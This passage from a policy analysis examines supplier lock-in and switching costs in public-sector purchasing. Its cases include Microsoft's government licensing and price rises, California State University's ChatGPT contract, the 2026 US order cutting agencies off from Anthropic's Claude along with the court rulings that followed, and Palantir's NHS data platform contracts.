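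Microsoft told ProPublica that its "sole goal" was to answer an urgent request from the administration while foreign hackers were attacking agencies. Faehl said that agencies were not obliged to buy, could use other vendors, and kept the upgrades because they performed well. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products but declined to name them. John Sherman, its chief information officer at the time, said "we knew it worked".

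Even if all of this is true, the agencies could still have been locked in. They had resisted G5 for years because of its price, then paid for it after a free trial. Faehl attributes the change to SolarWinds, which he says made customers aware of gaps in their security. The agencies may also have liked the product, or found that leaving had become too expensive. The salespeople's accounts are good evidence of what Microsoft hoped for, but weaker evidence of why any particular agency stayed.

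ProPublica did not publish what agencies used to pay for the products they dropped, so readers cannot separate lock-in from added features in this case. If the benefits office had been spending $300 per user a year on those products, G5 at an extra $252 saves it money. If it had been spending $100, it now pays $152 more for better security, for convenience or because it is locked in.

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which Microsoft approached about the free services in 2022, has a five-year, $4.65 billion order for Microsoft products that began in April 2025. The award data in OrangeSlices AI's *Veterans Affairs inks 5-year $4.7B Microsoft Enterprise Agreement* list Dell Federal Systems, a reseller, as the seller. The data don't connect the order to the 2021 offer or separate the cost of G5 from that of other Microsoft products.

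The order does show how little a formal competition may test. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists it as "full and open competition", and two companies bid. But the order was for Microsoft licences, so both were presumably offering to resell the same software. The Pentagon's $9.69 billion Microsoft agreement of May 2026 also went to Dell (GovCIO Media, *Pentagon Targets 'License Sprawl' With $9.69B Microsoft Contract*), and Quartz (2026) reported that Dell won it competitively. Competition between resellers can reduce their margins, but it doesn't put Microsoft at risk of losing the customer.

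Lawyers disagreed with Microsoft about whether agencies should have accepted the offer. Microsoft provided the consultants under written agreements that allow the government to receive free services, and treated the software as a "100% discount" on existing contracts. GSA later introduced the $1 AI prices in a similar way, by changing Carahsoft's price list. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued that Microsoft's offer might break the rule against gifts from contractors, and compared it to lending an agency a fleet of cars for a year in the hope of selling them to the agency. He knew of no earlier case that had applied the rule this way.

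ProPublica has since cited the episode as a warning about the $1 AI deals. The comparison is fair, but agencies in 2025 should find it easier to leave because they had several nearly free chatbots to choose from and usually had to do their own integration work. Microsoft has also made similar offers since. In June 2024 it offered rural hospitals a free year of the commercial equivalent of G5, and the agencies that moved to G5 after 2021 qualify for the free year of Copilot under OneGov.

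### Google's end of unlimited storage

For years Google gave qualifying schools and universities free unlimited storage. In February 2021 it announced that each institution would instead get 100 terabytes, shared among all its users, from July 2022 (Google, 2021). Google said this was enough for 100 million documents or 400,000 hours of video, and it expected more than 99% of institutions to fit within the limit. It said it wanted to ensure "fair distribution of this valuable resource". Google's help pages still list the 100-terabyte baseline.

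Large research universities were far over Google's storage limit. The University of Hawai‘i had almost 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes), about twenty times the limit, according to EdTech Magazine's *How Universities Are Responding to Google’s Storage Limits* (2023). Iowa State University had to cut its storage in Drive and Photos by more than 60% or its accounts would become read-only. Universities over the limit could delete files, move them elsewhere or buy a paid edition.

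The best-documented bill went to a private institution, Boston University. *University Negotiates Discount for New Google Workspace Charges* reports that storing the university's 6.5 petabytes would have cost about $900,000 a year under Google's original formula. With help from Internet2, a group that represents research institutions, the university negotiated a price of $171,000 a year for 2 petabytes. The four-year deal included a free first year, and the university planned to move the rest of its data to other services at little or no cost.

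Most of that saving came from storing less. At Google's original rate of roughly $138,000 per petabyte, 2 petabytes would have cost $277,000. Moving the other 4.5 petabytes therefore saved about $623,000 a year, and the lower rate saved about $106,000 more.

Google described the problem to the university as a "tragedy of the commons", in which a few users had consumed so much free storage that the service had become unsustainable. The university had 195,000 accounts, but 345 users generated 84% of its data, which supports Google's explanation. Google charged the institutions that cost it the most. If it had wanted to exploit their dependence, it could have charged for email and shared documents, which are much harder to replace than storage for old files.

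Two details weaken Google's case. The negotiated rate per petabyte was about 38% below the first quote, so that quote did not simply reflect what the storage cost. Tracy Schroeder, the university's head of information technology, also pointed out that Google had not given institutions tools to see who was using the space, and promised them only after announcing the charge. Google's charge is still the clearest example here of one that reflects cost, because the university could move more than two-thirds of its data and keep using everything else.

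### Paying more for an office suite with AI in it

An office can also end up paying for AI it didn't order, when a supplier adds AI to software the office already uses and raises the price. In December 2025, Microsoft announced higher prices for most of its office suites from July 2026, along with new AI, security and management features (Microsoft, 2025). According to IDC's *Microsoft 365 Price Increase Announcement December 2025* (2025), Microsoft used the added features to justify the increase. The table gives US commercial list prices per user per month.

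| Suite | Old price | New price | Increase | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office 365 E1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | 0% | Better AI chat, checks on web links |
| Microsoft 365 F1 | $2.25 | $3.00 | 33% | Better AI chat |
| Microsoft 365 F3 | $8.00 | $10.00 | 25% | Better AI chat |
| Office 365 E5 | $38.00 | $41.00 | 8% | Better AI chat |
| Microsoft 365 E3 | $36.00 | $39.00 | 8% | Better AI chat, email security, device management |
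| Microsoft 365 E5 | $57.00 | $60.00 | 5% | All the E3 additions, a security assistant, more device management |

The price rises do not match the features added. F1, a basic licence for frontline workers, went up in price by a third but gained only improvements to Microsoft's AI chat tool Copilot Chat and a way to measure its use. E1 gained the same things plus a security feature, and its price did not change. Office 365 E5 went up by $3, the same as Microsoft 365 E3, but gained much less.

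Microsoft (2026) says the price reflects the value of the whole suite, including improvements from earlier years, rather than individual features. This may be true, but buyers cannot check it, and they cannot decline the new features and renew at the old price.

Microsoft's new prices apply to both new and renewing customers, so comparing customers who can leave with those who cannot does not show whether lock-in explains the prices. Microsoft may not need to single out locked-in offices, since more than 430 million people use its office apps. Education prices did not change, which would be consistent with lock-in because schools can get Google's rival suite free, but Microsoft did not give that reason. The case casts doubt on whether features fully explain the new prices, but it does not establish lock-in as the cause.

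Government customers in the US face the same percentage increases, but federal rules slow the largest ones. *Advancing Microsoft 365 Government* (carolinestanford, 2025), a post on Microsoft's public-sector blog, states that increases would be limited to 10% in any one year. A 33% rise is therefore spread over three or four years.

The features can also take time to arrive, because Microsoft must certify them for each secure government cloud. The price of the Defense Department's version of G3 rises by 8%, the same as the ordinary government version, but it gets fewer of the additions Microsoft has listed for 2026. Copilot Chat in Word and PowerPoint is off by default in government versions, so an agency may pay for a suite with AI features that its staff cannot see.

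Microsoft's price change also shows that a percentage discount does not cap the price. The company told agencies that their OneGov discounts would stay the same but apply to the new list price after 1 July 2026. An agency that bought G3 in July therefore paid 8% more than one that bought it in June with the same discount.

Some public bodies limited price increases by signing early. Highland Council in Scotland began a three-year agreement with protected prices on 1 January 2026, according to Caithness Business' *Highland Council Locked In Best Prices as Microsoft Licences Increased Prices* (2026). The council still expected its annual cost for the same number of licences to rise by 6.5%, from £1.78 million in the first year to £1.90 million in the third. The agreement made this increase predictable, which helps a council that budgets annually.

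By contrast, AI sold separately has become cheaper for Swedish universities. Karolinska Institutet's *A new, lower price for Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that a national agreement for educational institutions cut the price of the full Copilot assistant from 320 to 175 kronor per user a month, a 45% reduction. Universities have some power to bargain over an optional extra because they can easily refuse it, whereas they can hardly refuse the word processor and email system that everyone already uses.

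### What Danish councils spend

Danish municipalities spent 313 million kroner on Microsoft licences in 2018 and 538 million in 2023, an increase of about 70%, according to DK Teknik's *Kommunerne er bundet til Microsofts stigende priser*. They spent at least 2.63 billion kroner over the six years. The trade outlet Version2 obtained the figures through a public records request.

Henrik Brix, who chairs the association of municipal IT managers, blamed a lack of competition. The municipalities buy through a joint purchasing body, and Microsoft was going to be the only option in the next three-year agreement. Brix said councils had no control over the negotiation and could only pay. Marie Bjerre, then the digital minister, agreed in a written answer to parliament that depending on one supplier was a problem and that monopolies tend to push prices up (Bjerre, 2024, *Svar på spørgsmål fra Betina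 Kastbjerg (DD)*).

However, a report by the government's expert group on large technology companies, excerpted in Københavns Kommune's *Politikersvar til Rasmus Steenberger (F)* (2025), noted that spending had also risen because councils were using more and more of the software's functions. At Microsoft's list prices, a council that moved everyone from the E3 suite to E5 would have paid 58% more with no price increase. If it had also added 9% more users, its bill would have risen by 72%, the same as the Danish total. There is no evidence that Danish councils did exactly this, but the total alone doesn't rule it out.

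The finance minister, Nicolai Wammen, made the same distinction about central government, which has a separate agreement. He said in *Supplerende svar på Udvalget for Digitalisering og Its spørgsmål nr. 114* (Wammen, 2025) that the increase since 2024 could come from more licences, licences with more security or higher prices per unit. The forecast in that answer falls from 560 million kroner in 2025 to 538 million in 2027 only because officials adjusted it for an assumed 2% annual price rise, so actual payments would stay about level.

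Denmark's regions, which run the country's hospitals, provide clearer evidence of rising prices. DKNYT's *Aarhus vil droppe Office-pakken* reported that the yearly subscription price rose for every region except Central Denmark, and that the Capital Region's cost went from 105 to 120 million kroner. If Central Denmark had the same software on similar terms, comparing it with the other four regions might show whether its contract, its size or its willingness to leave made the difference. The municipal total lacks this detail, so it is evidence of growing dependence but cannot show how much extra the councils paid because of it.

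### California State University's ChatGPT contract

California State University (CSU), a public system with more than 470,000 students and 63,000 staff, is the largest higher-education customer for ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's chatbot for universities. It signed its first contract in January 2025, for about $17 million over 18 months. According to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026), CSU did not invite bids. In May 2026 it renewed for three years at $13 million a year.

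According to payment records in LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*, CSU paid about $15 million for the year to June 2026, when up to 500,000 people could use the service, or $30 each. The renewal costs about $13 million a year for 675,000 people, or about $19 each. Part of the drop comes from counting more people, because the new licence lets recent graduates keep their accounts for a year, according to SJSU, one of the system's campuses. Divided among the original 500,000 people, the renewal would still cost only $26 each, 13% less than before.

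The price cut at CSU's first renewal is the opposite of what hold-up would predict, since a supplier that thought CSU could not leave would have had little reason to offer one. CSU also negotiated the right to cancel each year with advance notice, so it would pay the $39 million in most headlines only if it stayed for all three years. A university spokesperson said the price per subscriber was substantially lower than any other vendor had offered.

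Measured use is lower than the number of licences. The Orion's *Chatting it up with high priced bots* reported that people had activated more than 140,000 accounts by September 2025. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reported that roughly 47% of students and staff had activated accounts a year later. That is about 250,000 people, at a cost of $52 per activated account. Many of them may have opened ChatGPT once and never returned.

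Critics object to paying for ChatGPT Edu during budget cuts. CSU faces $144 million in cuts, and in January faculty delivered a petition to cancel the contract, arguing that ChatGPT Edu is "not designed, trained, or optimized for education" (Piedmont Exedra, *California State University renews controversial system-wide contract with OpenAI*, 2026). Two Chico State professors replied that without it some students would have to use the limited free version and everyone's data would be less secure. In October 2026, San Diego State students also called for cancellation (Hyson, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*, 2026).

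The University of California's (UC) deal may put more pressure on the price than the protests do. In November 2026 UC, the state's other large public system, agreed to give all its students and faculty ChatGPT Edu, according to LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026). Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026) reports a cost of $1.2 million a year from December. UC is smaller than CSU, but by far less than a factor of eleven.

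This looks like the textbook pattern of charging existing customers more than new ones, but the evidence is weak because UC campuses were already customers and the two contracts may allow very different amounts of use. When UC Davis renewed its own licences, the price fell from $240 to $144 per person a year, but UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* also lists daily limits and a weekly allotment of credits in the new contract. A cheaper licence with usage limits can cost more per question answered. Prices may also have fallen between May and November, in which case CSU could use its right to cancel to ask for the new rate.

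In *Universities Need AI Infrastructure* (September 2026), Smith argues that leaving an AI platform after several years of use means unwinding "an ecosystem" of routines, custom assistants and connections to other systems. That month, education ministers at a UNESCO meeting in Paris called for portable data and for schools to consider the total cost of AI before adopting it. Smith wants universities to control a model gateway, a layer between their applications and several suppliers' models that lets them replace one model with another. The Australian university UNSW is developing such a multi-model system alongside ChatGPT Edu, which it is giving to more than 80,000 people.

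Falling prices at CSU and UC Davis do not yet support Smith's forecast. Whether it proves right depends largely on what the universities build. CSU has 63 faculty-led projects that use AI to change how it teaches subjects from Japanese to computer science. A Japanese course that uses a chatbot for conversation practice could easily switch suppliers. But CSU would have to rebuild custom assistants that exist only inside ChatGPT, so the more of them its staff create before 2029, the less useful its right to cancel will be.

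## Claude cut off by government order in 2026

California's campuses have the right to leave their AI supplier but have not yet used it, whereas US federal agencies that relied on Claude were forced to leave. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered them to stop using Anthropic's products, and some staff lost access on the next working day. Economists usually have to infer switching costs from prices or repeat purchases, as Greenstein did with mainframes. Here the buyers switched on a known date, and for most of them the reason was unrelated to the product's quality or price.

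The evidence is limited because it comes mostly from spokespeople, leaked emails and a few anonymous employees, and because a court stopped the order after about five weeks.

### The order and the dispute behind it

Anthropic's contract terms barred the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The department wanted those limits relaxed, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company only wanted to keep safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump accused Anthropic of using its terms of service to try to "strong-arm" the department, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*.

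In a post on his social network, Trump ordered agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use" of Anthropic's technology but also allowed six months for a phase-out, so agencies could choose how fast to move. GSA removed Anthropic from its main contract schedule and its shared AI service the same day. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the military exclude a supplier on national-security grounds, and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

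Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added limits on surveillance after a public backlash.

### How the agencies fared

| Agency | Use of Claude | Alternative | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
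| Office of Personnel Management | Trial for drafting and summaries | Not stated | Stopped at once, little effect expected |
| Treasury | Coding, about 100 engineers | OpenAI's Codex, Gemini | Moved "easily" |
| State | Model in an internal chatbot | GPT-4.1 | Chatbot moved to an older model |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Chatbot for the whole department | ChatGPT, Gemini | Access cut off on 2 March |
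| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Model in an internal assistant | Gemini | Gradual move to Gemini |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot, one planned | Unclear | Promised to meet the six-month limit |
| Pentagon | Classified networks | OpenAI's models | Six-month phase-out |

Agencies could most easily stop using Claude where staff had barely started to use it. The personnel office had Claude in a test environment and told FedScoop that stopping "should not affect functions". The International Trade Administration, which had planned to automate research reports with Claude, said it no longer used the tool.

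Treasury's case is more informative because its engineers were using Claude in their daily work. A spokesman said the move to other tools had "proceeded easily". This is plausible, although Treasury had an interest in saying so because its secretary had just announced that it would drop Anthropic. Programmers' work ends up as code in ordinary files, which any rival's coding tool can read, so there was little to transfer. The group was also small, at a hundred engineers, and presumably changes tools more readily than most office workers.

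The State Department had designed StateChat, its internal chatbot, to run on several models, so officials could remove Claude and keep the others. Thousands of staff use the chatbot, which was built with software from the data company Palantir, to summarise, draft and translate. A person with direct knowledge of the system told FedScoop that the order had vindicated the multi-model design.

But the replacement was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released in April 2025. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup*, which summarises a Reuters report, called it outdated and not exactly an upgrade. State's staff kept the same chat window but got an older model behind it. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions about StateChat, but it may have chosen GPT-4.1 because that model was already connected and approved. If so, having a second model available saved the department from an interruption, but the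 quality of the service afterwards depended on whether anyone had kept that model up to date.

HHS did not use the six months. On Monday 2 March it told employees that they could no longer log in to Claude and should move their work to another approved tool, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. ChatGPT and Gemini were still available. FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* reported that HHS had launched ChatGPT a couple of months before it gave everyone Claude in December 2025. HHS therefore already had more than one supplier.

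In another email that same Monday, HHS described the shut-off as temporary and asked its divisions' technology chiefs to start contingency planning. They were to identify which systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace it, but not make changes yet. HHS had therefore switched off the chatbot before it knew what else in the department relied on Claude.

### The 18 months of lost work

An FDA employee told NOTUS that the decision, if confirmed, would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The FDA, which is part of HHS, has its own assistant, Elsa, which gave staff access to Claude and other tools. The agency had spent a year training its reviewers to write prompts. The employee said there was "no substitute" for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in serious scientific work, study reviews and regulatory writing.

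This is one anonymous employee's forecast, made in the first days and conditional on a decision that was not yet final. The employee could still reach Claude through Elsa at the time. The forecast also probably overstates the switching cost. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, about five months before the order, so the earlier part of the 18 months was spent on older models and remained useful through at least one change of model. Learning to ask precise questions and check the answers against a study report does not lock reviewers in, because they can do the same with Gemini.

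The reviewers would lose something narrower, namely their prompts tuned to Claude and their feel for where Claude goes wrong. The employee also doubted that Gemini could analyse complex scientific reports in depth. If the employee was right, the FDA was giving up a better product for a worse one, and the loss would continue after everyone had retrained. That loss would result from the order, but it would not be a switching cost, because a new customer choosing Gemini over Claude would bear it too.

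### Swapping the model and replacing the tool

The Pentagon had the hardest job replacing Claude. Until shortly before the order, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks, where Palantir hosted it. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones", and the magazine said this would take minutes.

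Palantir has a reason to describe models as interchangeable, because customers keep paying for the software around them. The claim is still consistent with what happened at the State Department, but it applies only to the model. The other layers of the product took much longer to change.

The Pentagon would have to disconnect each integration separately, and any replacement would need security approval before entering a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, called software changes there "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes months. If replacing Claude took as long, the technical work of switching would take up almost none of the six months.

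After the switch, staff have to learn the new model's mistakes. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to hand too much over to a machine, expects a slightly higher risk of it just after a change. Staff who have spent months with Claude know which of its answers to double-check, and they will keep looking for those errors while the new model makes different ones. Power users are the most exposed because they built the most elaborate workflows. This problem may never show up as a delay, since the new tool is running and everyone appears to be back at work.

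The Pentagon also had the advantage that, according to Kahn, it was using Claude more like a chatbot than an agent and had not connected it to anything that could launch a weapon. An organisation that let a model carry out long tasks across many systems would have more connections to rebuild and more behaviour to test when replacing it.

An agency first has to find out where it uses the product. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 lists of AI uses published by 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, but it considered that almost certainly an undercount. Treasury's list did not mention Claude, although a hundred Treasury engineers were using it.

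Some uses of Claude were hard for departments themselves to detect. The Department of Veterans Affairs had Claude in its cybersecurity operations centre through a product from Andesite AI, which accessed the model through Amazon's cloud. A department could search its contracts for "Anthropic" and miss a use like this.

### Two court cases

Anthropic sued in March. It brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the cases have so far had opposite results.

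In the first, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and one of the two supply-chain designations. She issued the injunction on 26 March and it took effect a week later. It covered 17 agencies, according to Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*. On 3 April GSA restored Anthropic to the position it had held before the order. By 6 April agencies were telling staff they could log back in (Swift, 2026, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*). The government appealed, but it also told the court it had withdrawn its earlier guidance and restored access, according to Mondaq.

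In the *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon could switch to other AI providers as long as it did so lawfully. The order did not require anyone to buy Claude, so an agency that had tried ChatGPT for five weeks and preferred it could keep using it.

On 27 August, exactly six months after Trump's order, Lin ruled against the government in full. She wrote that it had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* that government lawyers had argued that AI models are so enormous and opaque that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. Lin also pointed to the government's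 own use of Anthropic's Mythos model, which the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using.

In the second case, however, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted 2–1 on 25 September to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains the ruling. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation overseas. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that this was a security risk, and concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not to punish Anthropic for its opinions.

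Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as the kind of risk that justifies a blacklisting, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Both rulings stood at that point, so the military and its contractors may not use Claude, while civilian agencies may, and several do. The Energy Department's top technology official said "everybody wants" Claude, and the Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and again in July, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). HHS also went back to it. It is less clear whether Elsa ever returned to Claude, because the FDA had already begun moving it to Gemini.

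The legal position is still confusing for a buyer. On 2 September the commerce secretary said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". The next day the Pentagon's head of research posted that the company was still a designated supply chain risk.

### HHS says that only Claude will do

On 19 October, twelve days before the $1 offer for Claude was due to end, HHS announced plans to give Anthropic a sole-source award. According to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), HHS wanted a "limited continuity of services award" to keep Claude running while it prepared a competition, and it said that no other product could meet its needs.

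HHS listed those needs as chat, drafting, summarisation, data-analysis workflows, access for applications and administrative controls. ChatGPT and Gemini offer all of these in some form, and in March HHS had told staff to replace Claude with other approved tools from one day to the next. The listed needs are therefore not a reason why only Claude would be suitable.

The argument depends on how HHS defined the requirement. "The capability is specific to one provider," it wrote, because Claude is proprietary and "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment". If a department defines its need as keeping the product it already has, only the current supplier can meet it. A department that had installed Gemini could make the same case for Google. The notice is good evidence that HHS did not think it could move everyone by the end of October, but not that Claude can do something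 its rivals cannot.

Two items on the list, data-analysis workflows and connected applications, might have supported a better case. An office can switch to another chatbot for drafting and summarising right away, but these workflows and applications need rebuilding, testing and perhaps new security approval. If HHS had said how many there were and how long they would take to move, outsiders could have judged whether a temporary award would cost less than the disruption.

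Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned about the $1 deals, told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence on Claude. If switching was too painful or expensive, she said, HHS had negotiated badly despite the warnings. She thought the services described were fairly general and questioned the use of a sole-source award. She summarized the reasoning as "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going" and said this was not a normal justification.

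HHS did not respond to FedScoop, but the award has some justification. It is supposed to be temporary, and the department plans to follow it with a competition for agreements with several suppliers. HHS staff had already lost Claude once that year. It would also have been awkward to plan a long-term purchase of Claude when the president had ordered agencies not to use it and a court could have reinstated that order at any time.

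However, HHS knew the $1 offer's original expiry date when it launched Claude to the whole department in December 2025, and Anthropic's extension gave it an extra month. It could have held the competition for several suppliers whatever happened to Anthropic in court. Greenstein found that long experience with an incumbent mainframe supplier seemed to make sole-source awards more likely. That finding would have predicted the outcome fairly well, except that HHS's experience with Claude was less than a year old and included a five-week gap.

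There is no sign that Anthropic charged HHS extra for its dependence. The 40% token discount that Wilkinson reported eight days after the notice is open to every agency, so HHS could presumably get it too. The notice may still have cost HHS a larger discount. Large customers can often negotiate one, mainly by arguing that they might leave, and HHS had said in the published notice that it would not.

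### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second interruption affected all users. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 over cybersecurity concerns, days after Anthropic had unveiled the models. Anthropic said the rule forced it to take both models down for everyone at once, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

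American customers lost access to the models because of a rule about foreign nationals. Anthropic presumably could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, some of whom work for American companies and universities.

The administration lifted the restrictions at the end of June, and Anthropic announced the change on the night of the 30th. Edwards (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, reports that access returned on Anthropic's own platforms and its cloud partners' services on 1 July. The suspension had lasted 19 days. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to selected US-based organisations that the federal government had approved.

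The rule clearly covered public bodies outside the United States, and any that had started using either model lost access to it. There is no clear evidence that any ministry, council or hospital abroad had to interrupt a service, and the damage was probably small. The models were too new for anyone to have built much on them, and the rule covered only those two, so customers could presumably keep using older versions of Claude.

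Public bodies were lucky that the rule came early. A year after release, they would have had prompts, integrations and trained staff depending on the withdrawn models, and 19 days is a long time for an office that has to keep paying claimants. The limit on Mythos 5 continued after access returned in July, so foreign governments still could not buy Anthropic's most powerful model.

An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has cited the suspension as a warning to governments about relying on American AI. Cohere sells a rival product and would gain if governments heeded the warning. The facts support a more limited warning, that the US government can withdraw an American model from foreign customers overnight and has done so once. One case is little basis for predicting how often this will happen. A European buyer that moved to a Canadian supplier would depend on the Canadian government's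 decisions instead, which is the same type of risk, though perhaps a smaller one.

### What a second supplier is worth

Each cut-off affected only one company. In February agencies could still order ChatGPT and Gemini, and in June the rule applied to two Anthropic models. A second supplier is therefore useful protection, and keeping one has become cheap. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements that replaced the $1 offers have no minimum purchase, so an agency can keep both and pay only for the tokens it uses.

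The main expense of a standby model is the staff time needed to keep it ready. Suppose the benefits office has 60 standing prompts, and testing each one on a second model takes an hour, twice a year, for a total of 120 hours. If a sudden five-week cut-off without a standby would lose each of its thousand caseworkers an hour a week, the office would lose 5,000 hours. The testing is then worth doing if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 2.4%. If the standby would save only half the lost time, the threshold is 4.8%.

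These numbers are invented, and they leave out security approval for the second product, which could cost more than the testing. Nobody can yet say how likely a cut-off is, because 2026 has only two cases. But the thresholds are low enough that a large office would need to be quite confident in its supplier to skip preparing.

A licence for a second AI product does not guarantee a working replacement. HHS had ChatGPT for the whole department before it had Claude, and its staff could also use Gemini, but in October it still told suppliers that it could not do without Claude. The State Department had fewer tools to choose from, but it had built its chatbot, StateChat, so that the model could be changed, and StateChat kept its users after it lost Claude.

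Better contract terms with Anthropic would not have prevented either interruption, because a price cap, a long notice period or a right to transition help binds only the supplier, not a president or the Commerce Department. Anthropic had not raised its price and wanted to keep selling, so this was not hold-up. At most, a clause requiring the supplier to hand over conversations and settings in a usable format would have made the move quicker.

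The Pentagon would dispute that the risk came only from the state. In its view, it had come to depend on a product whose maker could decide which military tasks the product would perform, and the appeals court agreed that this was a legitimate worry. This is a real supplier risk, though it concerns terms of use rather than price, and any public body whose supplier can restrict a model should consider it. But it does not explain why health officials lost their chatbot, because HHS was not using Claude for warfare and its staff had no objection to Anthropic's terms.

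The effect of an order also depends on whom it is addressed to. The February order required agencies to stop using a company's technology. Running the model on their own machines would not have helped, because they would have had to switch it off themselves. The June rule restricted who could use two models that only Anthropic and its cloud partners could supply, so it took effect through the supplier. A foreign ministry with a copy of an open-weight model on its own computers could have kept using it under a similar rule, since no American company could have turned it off. Spreading its work across Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini would not have given a ministry the same protection, because all three suppliers are subject to the same government.

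## Palantir in the English health service: from £1 to a seven-year contract

The US agencies that lost Claude had mostly used it for a few months, but England's National Health Service (NHS) has relied on software from Palantir, which hosted Claude for the Pentagon, since March 2020. That month, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the NHS paid Palantir £1 for three months' help combining the data officials needed to manage the emergency, such as the number of free hospital beds. The resulting system, the Covid-19 Data Store, ran on Foundry, Palantir's main data product.

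### Six contracts in under four years

| Date | Value | Length | Rate per year | Open tender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | £1 | 3 months | £4 | No |
| July 2020 | About £1 million | 4 months | £3 million | No |
| December 2020 | £23.5 million | 2 years | £12 million | No |
| January 2023 | £11.5 million | 6 months | £23 million | No |
| June 2023 | About £25 million | 1 year | £25 million | No |
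| November 2023 | Up to £330 million | Up to 7 years | £47 million | Yes |

The campaign group Foxglove sued over the December 2020 deal, and the government conceded the case in spring 2021 (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*), but Palantir kept the work. When the two-year deal ended, NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, had not yet chosen a supplier for a permanent system, so it bought six more months and then another year.

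The permanent system is the Federated Data Platform (FDP). A group led by Palantir, with Accenture, PwC and two smaller partners, won the contract in an open tender. The health minister Preet Kaur Gill told MPs in June 2026 that, before the tender, officials had looked for British companies that could do the work and found none (Health and Social Care Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Palantir also had an advantage because it had run NHS data on Foundry for more than three years.

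Published figures for the contract differ. The award notice gives £182.2 million for the period to February 2027, roughly the first three years. Computer Weekly's *MPs call on NHS to scrap Palantir and its Federated Data Platform* gives £360 million over five years, or £480 million with extensions. These higher figures are probably the ceilings from the original tender.

The contract may also run for less than seven years. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, the NHS committed to three years, with options to add two years, then one, then one more, up to March 2031. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026) gives 2030 as the end, probably because NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023, although it began only in March 2024.

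### What the platform does

A hospital may keep its waiting list, theatre timetable and bed records in separate systems that cannot exchange data. The FDP sits on top of these systems and gives staff one combined view without copying everything into a central database (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). Hospital trusts, which run one or more hospitals, and integrated care boards, which plan and pay for care in a region, each have their own version and control the data in it. NHS England runs a national version, which it has used to organise vaccination programmes.

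The main tools help staff fill operating theatres, clean up waiting lists, track cancer patients and plan discharges, mostly by bringing records together and displaying them. Little of this is chatbot-style AI. The clearest use of a language model is a tool that drafts discharge summaries, which the government said in August 2025 it was piloting at Chelsea and Westminster, a London trust. The NHS therefore depends on the connected data and workflows, and replacing the language model would do little to reduce that dependence.

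If the NHS left Palantir, patient records would stay in each hospital's own record system, which removes the most worrying kind of lock-in. But a new supplier would have to rebuild the pipelines that carry data from those systems into the platform, and because the systems differ, it would have to do this for each trust. It would also have to recreate the rules about who may see which patient's data, and test them carefully, because a mistake could expose medical records.

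### Who owns the data, the model and the tools

The NHS owns its data, and Palantir may not sell it or use it to develop products, including by training an AI model. Palantir owns Foundry, but NHS England owns the tools it commissions and the "canonical data model", a standard way of describing things like patients, beds and dates so that every hospital's records mean the same thing.

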